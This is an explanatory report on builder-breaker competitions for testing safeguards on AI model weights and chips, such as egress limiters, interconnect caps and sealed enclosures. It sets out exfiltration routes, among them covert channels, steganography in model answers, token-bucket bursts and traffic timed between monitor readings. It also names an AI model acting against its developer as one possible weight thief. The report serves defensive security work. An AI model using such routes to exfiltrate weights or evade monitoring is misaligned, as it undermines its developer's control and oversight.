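# Builder-breaker competitions for testing safeguards on AI model weights and chips

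## What builder-breaker competitions are and which safeguards they would test

In a builder-breaker competition, teams of builders design safeguards to a common specification, and teams of breakers earn rewards for defeating them. A break is a demonstration that the rules accept as defeating a safeguard. Researchers and companies have run such contests on encryption software, chip designs and small electronic devices. The same format could test safeguards that protect trained AI models from theft and restrict what AI chips can do, especially devices that cap how much data can leave a data centre or pass between chips.

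One reason to bring in rivals is that designers who attack their own safeguard try the attacks they can think of, which are mostly the ones they have already defended against. Expertise only partly solves this problem. The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for its report *Securing AI Model Weights*, and noted that even some senior security specialists did not know of certain attack tools or assumed that nobody could make them work. Specialists also underestimate how cheap some tools have become. RAND cites a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

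Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* that the usual tests check whether a chip does what its specification calls for, and rarely check whether it also permits something malicious. For a device that caps data flow, the usual test would confirm that the cap holds on the ordinary network port, while a breaker would look for a covert channel. This is a route that the designers did not intend to carry data, so the device may not count what passes through it.

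Before anyone builds, organisers have to set a threat model, a scope and a service test. The threat model specifies who the attackers are and what access, knowledge and resources they have. The scope lists the targets and kinds of attack that the rules allow. The service test checks that a safeguard still lets legitimate work through at the required speed, so that a builder can't win with one that blocks everything.

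### How the format differs from other security tests

Four more familiar kinds of test overlap with the builder-breaker format, and a sponsor could reasonably ask why one of them would not do.

| Kind of test | Who builds the target | Who attacks it | Who gets paid | What the sponsor learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder-breaker competition | Several teams, to one specification | Rival teams or outside breakers | Both sides, according to score | Which designs held up best, and which kinds of attack worked across designs |
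| Penetration test | The owner of a system, or its suppliers | A firm that the owner hires | The firm, for its time | Ways into one system that a small team found in a fixed period |
| Bug bounty | The vendor or owner | Outsiders, sometimes after vetting | Whoever reports a valid flaw | Individual flaws, with little about who looked and found nothing |
| Capture-the-flag contest | Usually the organisers, often with planted flaws | Contestants | The winners, if there are prizes | How skilled the contestants are and how well their methods work |
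| Laboratory certification | The vendor | Laboratory staff, following a published standard | The laboratory, usually by the vendor | Whether the product meets the standard |

Builder-breaker competitions differ from penetration tests and bug bounties largely in what they pay for. A penetration tester usually earns the same fee regardless of what they find, while a bounty hunter is paid only for finding a flaw. A builder-breaker competition also rewards teams for making the safeguard strong. Several teams build to the same specification, so the organisers can see whether an attack defeats one careless design or the whole approach.

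Builder-breaker competitions are most often confused with capture-the-flag contests. In the standard capture-the-flag format, as Paria and colleagues describe it, contestants solve security challenges to obtain a "flag" that proves they succeeded. In Hack@DAC, a series that began in 2018, the organisers give teams the full design of a chip with flaws inserted on purpose, so they can check each team's findings against a list. Builder-breaker organisers have no such list, because nobody knows how many flaws a builder left behind. If no breaker succeeds, the safeguard may be strong, or the breakers may have been weak or busy elsewhere.

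Hardware flaws also tend not to yield a simple flag. Paria and colleagues note that contestants may instead have to submit the faulty component, the security property that fails, the sequence that triggers the failure, and evidence from simulation, formal proof or physical measurement. A contest on AI hardware would probably need similarly detailed evidence.

An event's name is a poor guide to its format. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs an "embedded capture the flag" (eCTF) in which students both defend and attack physical devices over a semester, according to MITRE Engenuity's *eCTF Award Ceremony 2024* (2024). This makes it a builder-breaker competition. Raspberry Pi also used the phrase "capture the flag" for a contest on its RP2350 chip, but that was closer to a bounty in the table's terms, because the company had built the only target. It offered $10,000 to the first outsider to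 extract a secret within a month, according to Halfacree, in *Raspberry Pi Announces the Winners of Its RP2350 Capture the Flag Contest*.

### Model weights and controls on AI chips

Model weights are the learned numbers in a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model if they have enough computing power and know its architecture (the layout of its network), which RAND thought a thief might infer from the weights themselves. A thief avoids nearly all of the expense of producing the model. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two 2023 models. It estimated that running such a model costs under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

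Theft also removes the developer's control over use. Developers train many of their restrictions on harmful requests into the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda drawn from interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts, cites research in which a small amount of further training removed those restrictions while the model kept its abilities. A developer also cannot recall a copy once it is circulating. According to RAND, copies of at least one model that ranked among the best of its day, and perhaps of a second, were already circulating outside the developer's control by 2024.

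The size of model weights helps the defender. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, and RAND expected them to grow. Exfiltration, the unauthorised movement of data out of a protected system, therefore takes either a fast connection or a long time. Defenders can use this to their advantage with a rate limiter, a device or program that caps how much data passes a point in a given time. A rate limiter on the traffic leaving the servers that hold the weights imposes an egress limit.

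Such a limit addresses only some attacks. RAND listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories and warned that strong security against one category does not protect an organisation from the others. An attacker who steals a storage device, or who trains a second model to imitate the first from its answers, does not need to send the weights through the limiter.

A hardware control is a feature of an AI chip, or of the board, network card or casing around it, that enforces a rule about the chip's use or records whether users followed it. One proposed control, an interconnect limit, would cap traffic between groups of chips to make it hard to train large models while still letting people run models. Other proposals put a monitoring processor beside the chip and seal both in a protective enclosure. The enclosure may resist entry or provide tamper evidence, which means physical features that show that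 someone has opened or altered the device.

The likely attacker depends on the safeguard. A company that guards its own weights wants the safeguard to hold. But if a government or a treaty imposes a control on chips, the data centre's owner may try to defeat it, with the device in its own building for years. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of the monitored-and-sealed design, lists secret tampering inside a known data centre among the main threats, along with corruption of the manufacturing process. It also considers a state that avoids the control by stockpiling or secretly making chips without it, which no contest on the device could test.

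Mathematicians can prove software correct, and Gekker and colleagues propose such proofs for some safeguards, including network equipment with a verified guarantee that a machine cannot upload more than a set amount. For the attack routes it covers, a proof would be better evidence than any number of failed attacks in a competition. According to the hardware-guarantees study, physical defences such as casings, seals and sensors are much harder to verify by formal proof, and existing tamper protection would probably not suffice for high-stakes international use. Breakers would be most useful on those physical parts and on attack routes that a proof's model leaves out.

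### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

A claim that a safeguard "works" means little unless it specifies the attacker. The usual terms come from RAND's 2024 report, which sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reproduces the definitions in full.

| Class | Staff | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting position |
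|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; insiders have far less money and skill but significant access |
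| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from a variety of professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades |

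Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond one to one with the classes, and their definitions are worded more tentatively at higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" operations in the highest class, so even SL5 does not guarantee that a system will withstand them.

The classes describe operations, so one country can run operations of several classes. RAND estimated that each of the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and it reserved OC5 for operations against the few targets those states care about most. A company whose weights are valuable but not a national priority might sensibly plan for OC4.

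The budgets cover a single operation and exclude what the attacker already has. RAND pointed out that a state reuses tools and access across many targets, so one more attack costs it far less than it would cost a newcomer. Giving a team of breakers $10 million in a contest would therefore not make it an OC4 attacker.

The evidence for the upper classes is also weaker. The experts RAND consulted agreed fairly well on what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do, but much less on OC4 and OC5. Many of the national security specialists among them said that the vast majority of major state operations they knew of had never become public.

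### How far such contests have come

Most of the safeguards that such a contest would test at the highest level, Security Level 5 (SL5), do not yet exist as finished products. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice at leading AI developers does not reach SL5, and the institute's task force is drafting a standard and building prototypes. Nevo, who led the RAND study that defined the levels, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility or plan could make full use of the most advanced AI systems while defending them against a top-priority state operation. Both judgements therefore use the same definitions. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, provides a design for the data centre itself that relies on strict partitioning and one-way data links.

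Chip enclosures are at a similar stage. Gekker and colleagues describe a "secure weight module", a sealed, tamper-resistant device that would hold the weights and do all the computing with them, and estimate that it is several years from production. Leading firms' estimates for tamper resistance against state attackers range from 18 months to four years. Certification offers little help in the meantime. The obvious choice is FIPS 140-3, the American standard for cryptographic devices, but Gekker and colleagues observe that its designers did not explicitly have state attackers in mind.

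Companies can hire red teams, groups that imitate an attacker. Gekker and colleagues write that commercial teams are generally available to simulate OC3 and some OC4 attackers, though often at a high price, and that none can fully simulate OC5. Three of the paper's authors, including Gekker, work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, as the paper discloses. This interest is some reason to discount their call for more red-teaming, but hardly a reason to discount their admission that commercial teams fall short. To address the shortfall, Nevo proposes that American intelligence and military agencies attack important AI systems in "live-fire" exercises every quarter, and that the government maintain testbeds where specialists can try to break into AI hardware.

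Neither of those proposals is a competition. A search in December 2026 found no contest, run or announced, that targets an egress limiter, an interconnect limiter or a tamper-resistant enclosure for AI chips, and no proposal for one. For limiters, the search covered only research preprints, so it could have missed an announcement in the news or on a company's website. The closest proposal is from Gekker and colleagues, who recommend contests in which teams alternate between designing services and attacking them, but their aim is to make AI-written code more secure.

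The evidence therefore has to come from contests on comparable targets. Some had the full builder-breaker form:

- *Logic locking*, a technique that adds secret-key circuitry to a chip design so that the chip works properly only with the right key. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) describes a contest in which blue teams locked designs and red teams attacked them.
- *WhibOx*, which Paria and colleagues class as a developer-versus-attacker competition. Developers publish encryption programs with a secret key buried inside, and attackers try to dig it out.
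- *MITRE's eCTF*, on small physical devices.
- *Amazon's Nova AI Challenge*, in which some university teams hardened AI coding assistants and others attacked them, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

The academic contest Build It, Break It, Fix It applied the same idea to ordinary software. In the *AI-based Hardware Attacks (AHA!) Challenge*, held at the hardware security conference IEEE HOST in May 2026, the attackers went first instead. Red teams used language models to hide malicious changes in small circuits, and blue teams then had to find them.

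Other events had targets closer to AI hardware but were less like builder-breaker competitions, because outsiders attacked a product that its makers had supplied. One was Raspberry Pi's RP2350 contest, which ended with five successful attacks. Another was a 2020 bug bounty on experimental secure processors, run by DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. A participant's account, Synack's *How I hacked my way to the top of DARPA's hardware bug bounty*, mentions completing a capture-the-flag event to get in. The blockchain company Oasis kept a bounty open until the end of 2025 on its live confidential-computing system, which processes data inside a protected area of the processor. Cloud companies now offer the same type of technology for guarding model weights while they are in use.

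Even the larger of these contests were small by RAND's measure. The logic-locking event drew a little over 40 experts in 18 teams for about two and a half months. If all of them, including the builders, had worked full-time, they would have put in eight to nine person-years, which in labour alone is near OC3. RAND's definition of OC4 implies 100 person-years for one operation, and OC5 implies thousands.

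Breakers in the logic-locking, WhibOx and RP2350 contests were after a short secret, such as a key, so success was easy to recognise. An egress limiter, by contrast, protects terabytes of data and lets some out by design. A breaker who gets a few extra bytes past it has shown a flaw but is nowhere near stealing a model.

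## What a rate limiter has to stop

To tell a harmless leak from a theft, organisers need a claim with numbers in it. For a rate limiter, the claim has two parts. The first is that no attack within the scope can get more than a stated amount of data past the device in a stated time. The second is that this cap is low enough that an attacker who uses all of it still can't steal the model before someone steps in, or still can't train a large new model.

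A sponsor who asks whether a rate limiter works is usually asking, without noticing, both whether its cap holds and whether the cap is low enough to protect the weights. Suppose a device limits outgoing traffic to 1 TB a day, and a hundred breakers spend a year failing to get one extra byte past it. The cap holds, but if the weights also total 1 TB, a thief can take them in a day. Now suppose the cap is 10 GB a day, and a breaker finds a covert channel that carries an extra kilobyte per second. The cap doesn't hold, but stealing the same weights still takes about 99 days, down from 100.

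### Theft time and the chance of detection

The time to steal a model is its size divided by the bandwidth that the attacker can use:

T = M / B

Stealing the weights takes T = M / B days, where M is the size of the weights and B is the amount of data the attacker can get out per day. For 1 TB of weights under a cap of 10 GB a day, T is 1,000 / 10, or 100 days. Spread evenly, 10 GB a day is about 116 kilobytes per second, slower than most home broadband. If the attacker can compress the weights tenfold before sending them, M falls to 100 GB and T to 10 days.

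A slow theft helps the defender only if something happens in the meantime. The model may go out of date, or somebody may notice and cut the connection. Let p be the chance that the defender detects the theft on any given day. The chance that the thief goes unnoticed for all T days is then

(1 − p)^T

With p at 1%, a 100-day theft escapes notice about 37% of the time and a 10-day theft about 90% of the time. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, use this pair of formulas to model a theft from servers that answer users' requests. Compression matters a great deal, because the time sits in the exponent:

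| Compression of the weights | Days to steal 1 TB at 10 GB a day | Chance of escaping notice, p = 1% | Chance of escaping notice, p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 10 times | 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 16 times | 6.25 | 94% | 52% |
| 100 times | 1 | 99% | 90% |

In the right-hand column, tenfold compression turns a theft with one chance in about 38,000 into one with better than one chance in three.

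A sponsor can also work backwards from the risk it will accept to the cap it needs. If q is the highest acceptable chance of an unnoticed theft, the cap has to make the theft take at least ln(q) / ln(1 − p) days. For q = 10% and p = 1%, that is about 229 days, so the cap for a 1 TB model would be about 4.4 GB a day, or 0.44 GB a day if the thief can compress the weights tenfold.

The least certain number is p. The 1% is only an illustration, and Brown and colleagues assume a fixed daily rate for simplicity. A fixed rate implies that a thief should always send as fast as the cap allows. Real monitoring is more likely to catch a large transfer than a small one, so the thief has to trade speed against stealth, as Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*. They add that this trade-off doesn't apply to a thief who can take the whole model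 in a single operation, because the weights will be gone by the time anyone responds.

In the formula, a theft also ends as soon as it is detected. If operators take three days to respond, a ten-day theft only has to go unnoticed for the first seven, and its chance of success rises from 90% to 93%. The formula also gives a partial copy no value. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it, which seems right for most purposes, but a thief who already had half from an earlier attempt would need only the rest.

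### How much of the cap an attacker can use

The attacker's bandwidth B can be well below the cap. If a defender inspects outgoing traffic and lets through only what looks like answers to users, the thief has to hide the weights inside those answers, a practice known as steganography. For this case Brown and colleagues split B into three factors:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

E is the data sent to each user per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. The factor c is the fraction of the original size that remains after compression, so tenfold compression gives c = 0.1.

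Suppose a thief controls 10,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the data each receives. An account that gets ten pages of text a day receives roughly 30 kilobytes, so the thief collects about 30 MB a day and would need some 90 years to assemble 1 TB. If each account also gets images and half an hour of speech, it might receive 10 MB a day. The thief would then collect 10 GB a day and finish in 100 days. A company that adds voice or video to its product therefore weakens its defence, even if it leaves the limiter unchanged.

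A cruder thief ignores the answers and sends the weights over whatever network capacity is free. Operators have to set the cap above average traffic so that customers don't lose service at busy times, and anyone who has taken over the servers can use the difference. With a cap of 10 GB a day and ordinary traffic of 7 GB, a thief can take 3 GB a day without displacing any customer, so stealing 1 TB would take 333 days. Using the full 10 GB would cut this to 100 days, but customers would stop getting answers. One reader of the text-compression post asked whether somebody would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. Somebody almost certainly would, so the theft time under the full cap is a worst case that assumes very slow defenders.

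The cap in the claim has to cover the total flow through every exit that an attacker might use at once. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If every server had its own allowance of 10 GB a day, this attacker could move 100 TB a day, enough to take a 1 TB model in under 15 minutes.

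The size M needs the same care. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), by what they call sixteenfold. Their figures, 1.15 bits per parameter instead of 16, work out nearer to fourteenfold, but either ratio is far above the twofold or fourfold compression that companies commonly use when they run models. After the thief's side restored the model with further training, using about 0.01% as much data as the original training, it had lost only 1.6% in accuracy on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam.

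It is less clear whether the result carries over to the largest models. Brown and colleagues suggest that compression of up to 160 times may be possible for a model with 70 billion parameters. They base this on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, and did not restore that model and test it. Still, it would be risky for a builder to assume that weights can't be compressed. The claim should also state the format in which M is measured. If a company already stores its weights at a quarter of their original size, a sixteenfold reduction from the original is only a fourfold reduction from the file on its servers.

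Some secrets are too small for an egress limit to protect. Many companies adapt a public model to their own needs with a LoRA, a small add-on file that changes the model's behaviour. In an example from Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, a thief could steal a 100 MB add-on in 2.4 hours over a connection that carries 1 GB a day. The research ideas behind a model are smaller still, and RAND notes that they can leak through conversations or a visible screen. An egress limit protects very large files, and its specification should list the files it is meant to cover.

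### Bursts and the token bucket

Legitimate traffic comes in bursts, so a limiter that enforced the same rate in every millisecond would either block normal work or need a very high limit. A common solution in networking is the token bucket, in which "tokens" are permits to send data, not the word fragments that language models process.

The bucket starts full, with room for b bytes' worth of permits. Every byte that leaves uses up one permit, and the device adds new ones at a steady rate r until the bucket is full again. When the bucket is empty, data has to wait or the device discards it. A server that has been quiet can therefore send a burst of up to b at full speed, after which it can send only at rate r. Over any period of length t, the most that can leave is

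b + r × t

For such a device, "the cap holds" should mean that this bound is met over every period, however short and whenever it starts. A simpler device that counts bytes and resets its counter at midnight fails that test, because a sender could use one day's 10 GB just before midnight and the next day's just after, sending out 20 GB within minutes.

The burst allowance also shortens the theft. A thief who waits for a full bucket gets the first b bytes almost at once and needs (M − b) / r for the rest. With r at 10 GB a day and b at 5 GB, stealing a model compressed to 100 GB takes 9.5 days instead of 10. With b at 100 GB, it takes only as long as the network needs to transfer the model. An engineer might well choose a bucket that large, for example to let a nightly backup through, and the specification sheet would still list a long-run rate of 10 GB a day.

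### How low an egress limit can go

Most of this work builds on a 2024 proposal by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. As Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues summarise it, if the only wire out of a set of AI chips carries at most 100 GB a day, even someone with full control of the chips can't take out more than that each day. The limiter can be simple, and it doesn't have to recognise an attack. But the company can't set the cap below the amount of data it has to send its customers.

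For a popular model this is a serious problem. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues estimate that OpenAI sends out about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model's weights take up about 1 TB, so an attacker could take the weights in one day under a cap just large enough for customers. These are guesses, which they invite readers to correct. One reader suggested 1 to 10 TB for each data centre's daily output and 1 to 10 TB for the weights, figures that were accepted in a reply as roughly right. The theft time depends only on the ratio of the weights' size to the daily output, so at the unfavourable end of the reader's ranges, with 1 TB of weights and 10 TB of daily output, the theft takes 2.4 hours.

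Greenblatt's answer was to shrink the legitimate traffic. Text compresses much better than weights do, so a company can compress each answer inside the protected area, send the short version through the limiter and expand it outside. The cap can then come down by the same factor. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues measured how far this could go, starting from the case in which 1 TB of text leaves each day and the model is 1 TB:

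| How the answer leaves | Test material | Size compared with the original text | Days to steal the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | None | 100% | 1 |
| Compressed with a general language model | Chatbot conversations | 18% | About 5 |
| Compressed with a model adapted to the topic | Chatbot conversations | 9% | About 10 |
| Rewritten more briefly, then compressed | Maths and coding answers | About 3% | About 20 |
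| Sent as ten yes-or-no answers | Maths, science and coding problems | 0.06% to 0.4% | 250, if it worked every time |

The compression in the second and third rows is lossless, so the user gets exactly the text that the model wrote. It uses a language model to predict the next word, and predictable words take very little space to encode. Choosing the adapted model from the user's question alone raised the compressed size only from 9% to 10%. The 20-day figure for rewriting is cautious, since 3% would give 33 days.

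The method in the last row is more speculative. A small model outside the limiter drafts an answer, and the large protected model helps by answering ten yes-or-no questions about the draft. The protected side can work out the small model's questions for itself, so only the ten answers, one bit each, have to cross the limiter. On easier test sets, the exchange fixed 23% to 72% of the problems the small model had got wrong on its own, and on harder ones 7% to 38%. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues say the method isn't ready for use. For a contest specification, their results support at most the ten days in the third row for ordinary conversation, and only for text. A thief who can compress the weights sixteenfold would cut that to about 15 hours.

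#### Checking the answers

Another approach leaves the cap alone and reduces the share of traffic that a thief can use. The question, the weights and a series of random choices together determine a language model's answer. In the method of Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, the provider fixes the random choices in advance with a number called a "seed". A separate trusted server can then repeat the calculation and check whether the model would have produced each word. A thief who hides data in an answer has to change some of the words, and the check finds the changes.

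The checker can't find all the hidden data. Repeating the same computation does not always give the same output, because of small differences in how chips round numbers, so the checker has to tolerate some variation. A careful thief can hide data within that tolerance. On a model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues put the remaining leak at under 0.5% of the information in the traffic, which slows the thief by a factor of more than 200. For a 1 TB model and 1 TB of daily traffic, the theft would take over 200 days instead of one.

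The rate at which the check wrongly flags an honest server is less certain. The abstract puts it below 0.01, while the list of contributions gives 0.01%, a hundred times lower. The difference matters to a company that answers millions of requests. The scheme also requires trusting the checking server, and it does not stop a model from revealing its weights as part of its intended behaviour.

The benefits of compression and checking don't multiply. With the check in place, a thief can hide about 5 GB a day in the answers, so the theft takes 200 days. Compressing the text on its way out doesn't stretch that to 2,000 days, because the hidden data looks like part of the answer and doesn't shrink. The cap, at 100 GB a day after tenfold text compression, is a fallback. If the attacker defeats the check, the theft still takes ten days. A thief who compresses the weights sixteenfold needs only 12.5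 days with the check working, or 15 hours with it defeated. A contest would have good reason to test the limiter and the checker separately, since a defender relies on the limiter when the checker has failed.

#### Anthropic's limits and the SL5 draft

At least one leading developer already uses egress limits. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the environments that hold its weights, as one of more than 100 security measures introduced with Claude Opus 4. It gave no figure for the limit and did not claim that the limit was low enough yet, but it expected rates to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to take the weights before detection.

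Anthropic is even more cautious in the longer report that accompanied the announcement, where it calls the limits an experimental control and a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, should that become necessary. The security standard that the limits helped to meet also does not cover state attackers who target the company specifically, or insiders with access to systems that process the weights. Setting a limit had an early benefit, because it forced the company to find out which data was leaving its systems and why. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, still lists limits and monitors on internet-bound traffic and on traffic between clusters. It rates standard security tools of this kind as a "moderately effective" extra defence against backdoors that an AI model might plant in the company's code.

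The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is much stricter. It proposes keeping the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connection. Hardware must limit how much data leaves each enclave, and operators must regularly test whether they can get data out. Anything too large for the limit must travel on encrypted physical media. That rule would make it hard to train one model across several sites, which the draft lists as an open problem.

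The draft describes the limit as a hard cap that prevents theft even if nobody detects the attempt. Hardware can enforce a cap, but whether the cap prevents theft depends on how low it is set, and the draft leaves operators to choose a level that suits their model's size and their likely attackers. The draft says the idea depends on the weights being much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, and it requires other controls where they are not. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a laboratory that uses its best model for its own research, which can meet this condition more easily than a public chatbot can. They also suggest ways to save bandwidth, such as removing the model's written-out reasoning and sending only its conclusions.

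An organiser who borrowed this requirement for a contest would have to supply the missing figures. A complete egress claim might be that over any period of t days, no more than 1 GB plus 0.5 GB × t leaves by any route in scope, whatever software runs on the servers. A 1 TB model, compressed by a factor of at most 20, would then need at least 98 days to leave. Breakers can attack the egress limit directly. The 98-day minimum follows from that limit by arithmetic, unless somebody shows that the weights compress further.

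### Interconnect limits

For an interconnect limit, "low enough" refers to how much the cap slows the training of a large model while leaving room for inference (running a finished model), since there is no file to steal.

A rate limiter works because training a model requires far more communication between groups of chips than answering users does. When many groups train one model, each usually works on different data with its own copy. After every step the groups exchange gradients, the corrections each has calculated for the model's weights, and a full set of gradients is about as large as the model. Copies that only answer users don't need to exchange data with one another. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the rates for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. One exchange of gradients is about 1.3 TB, so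 with a step every ten seconds or so, each group would have to send and receive on the order of 100 GB per second. A group of 72 chips that only answers questions would need about 1.4 MB per second, roughly 100,000 times less.

#### The July 2026 experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin then tried the idea on real hardware, in a study published in July 2026. They rented two servers, or nodes, each with two of Nvidia's A100 chips, and recorded the traffic between them during several kinds of work:

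| Work | Traffic between the two nodes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two language models | 2 to 3 GB per second |
| Low-communication training | Mostly none, with peaks of 150 to 200 MB per second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kB per second |
| Answering text questions | About 10 kB per second |

They settled on a limit of 1 MB per second, with a second alarm if more than 2 GB crossed within an hour. All the inference work stayed under 1 MB per second once it was running, though image generation came close. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the limit. A contest's service test would have to include that step, and an exception for it would be an obvious target for breakers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, or sending each model through a server that the inspector trusts.

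The figure of 1 MB per second is also specific to this small set-up. Their estimate for a group of 72 chips serving DeepSeek-R1 is higher. They propose that an inspector start with a default limit of 1 to 10 megabits per second (1 MB is 8 megabits). A data centre's owner could then argue for a higher limit by showing that the centre's legitimate work needed it.

The most interesting test used DiLoCo, a published method for training over slow connections. Each node trains alone for many steps, 500 in this test, before exchanging results. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the monitoring system still flagged the training because peaks of 150 MB per second stand out against text traffic of 10 kB.

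Detecting the low-communication run is easier than preventing it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin write that a hard limit of 1 MB per second would stop forbidden training from finishing in a reasonable time. Their figures support this for ordinary training, where 10 TB takes about 83 minutes to transfer at 2 GB per second and nearly four months at 1 MB per second. But the low-communication run needed only 100 GB, which would transfer in about 28 hours at the lower rate. If that run otherwise took about as long as the ordinary one, the limit would slow it roughly twentyfold. Elsewhere they suggest that a reasonable limit would slow training about a hundredfold. The ratio would be different in a real data centre, where more chips finish each step sooner and larger models have more to exchange. Even so, for the one evasion the study tried, there is better evidence that a rate limiter could detect the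 training than that it could prevent it.

The monitor took a reading only every 15 seconds, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that traffic timed to fall between readings could avoid the rate alarm until it set off the hourly one. A monitor that took readings more often would cost considerably more to build. A hard limit doesn't depend on the readings, which is one reason to prefer a device that blocks traffic over one that only reports it.

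Sarbakysh and Moskvin's version runs as software on machines that the inspected party controls, and they call it "trivially spoofable". An average developer could hide violations without much effort, they write, let alone a state. The monitor also watched only the connections that their experiments used and ignored the other network ports and management links that a real server has. The study supports the claim that a low enough cap exists for small models and a few kinds of work, but it provides almost no evidence that a cap would hold against someone trying to get round it. They put basic red-teaming near the top of their list of further work. They also mention a concurrent prototype by a group called Amodo, which enforces the limit on separate network processors and so is closer to something that builders could enter in a contest.

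#### Which training the cap has to prevent

The four-chip experiment used models small enough to fit on a single node. This favours the evader, because low-communication training normally requires every node to hold a complete copy of the model. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, which proposes a similar limiter, relies on the model being too large for that. It targets a future model with 60 trillion parameters, which Lucid takes to be ten times the size of today's largest. The working data for training such a model would fill the fast memory of at least 36 "pods" of 72 chips each. The pods would therefore have to communicate throughout every training step, and exchanging results less often would not help the evader much.

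Lucid recommends a cap of 1 gigabit (125 MB) per second for each pod, averaged over a minute. That is 125 times the limit in the four-chip experiment, but only about three and a half times as much per chip. The cap is at least double what Lucid calculated as the heaviest legitimate load, a stream of images arriving for the model to analyse. Lucid estimates that training the 60-trillion-parameter model would take at least 350 times as long with this cap as without it. A secret effort with 720,000 chips would need about four years. The slowdown is inversely proportional to the cap, so a cap of 10 gigabits per second would reduce the factor from 350 to 35. An owner who negotiates a generous allowance for busy periods could therefore avoid most of the slowdown without tampering with anything.

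The cap produces only part of that slowdown. Lucid's design also sends each incoming request to a randomly chosen pod, so that pods can't easily pass work to one another. Lucid calculates that the slowdown might drop to as little as a factor of 25 if the data centre's owner could decide which pods sit behind which router, so it wants an inspector to reshuffle the assignments regularly. Breakers might do better to attack the reshuffling than the limiter.

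These figures deserve less weight than measurements because, according to Lucid, an AI research tool generated the analysis and nobody has yet built or attacked the design. Its guesses do lean towards the attacker. For example, it assumes that training runs without faults or delays.

Both works leave out a good deal of important training. A cap between pods does not slow the training of a model that fits inside one pod. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, consists mostly of inference with a small amount of conventional training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether a cap would hinder it, or would hinder methods that adjust only a small fraction of the weights. A testable claim about an interconnect cap therefore has to specify the cap, the model size, the kind of training and the slowdown.

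Lucid says it is building a working version for red-teaming at a partner's data centre in the coming months. Attackers there could test whether the cap and the random routing can be bypassed. Testing the 350-fold figure would mean trying to train a model efficiently within those limits, which calls for expertise in distributed training more than in breaking hardware.

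## Deciding what counts as a break and what breakers may use

Suppose a builder enters a limiter and claims that it lets no more than 100 kB per second out of a group of servers. At that rate, at most 25.9 GB can leave during a 72-hour attack. The organisers give the breakers control of everything behind the limiter, hand them a file of random data and set up a receiver outside. If more than 27.2 GB of the file (the cap plus 5%) reaches the receiver intact, the attack counts as a break.

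A mistake in any part of the rule defining a break can lead organisers to count a false break or miss a real one. The breakers' access matters as much as the rule, because a limiter that withstands every attack over the network might still fail quickly against someone with physical access to the hardware.

### The threat model for the example

The attacker in this example has already taken over the servers, and could be an intruder, a dishonest employee or an AI model acting against its developer. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues covers all three threats. The attacker wants to get a large file out, has 72 hours before anybody responds, and doesn't care about being noticed. In the basic version, the attacker can't touch the limiter itself.

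Breakers get the servers from the start. Thiergart and colleagues want a bandwidth limit to prevent theft "even if other security measures fail", so a test of the limit has to begin after those measures have failed. If breakers had to get into the servers first, they might spend most of the 72 hours on that and hardly attack the limiter.

The 72 hours cover only the official run. A real thief could prepare for months, so breakers should get a copy of the limiter to study for some weeks beforehand.

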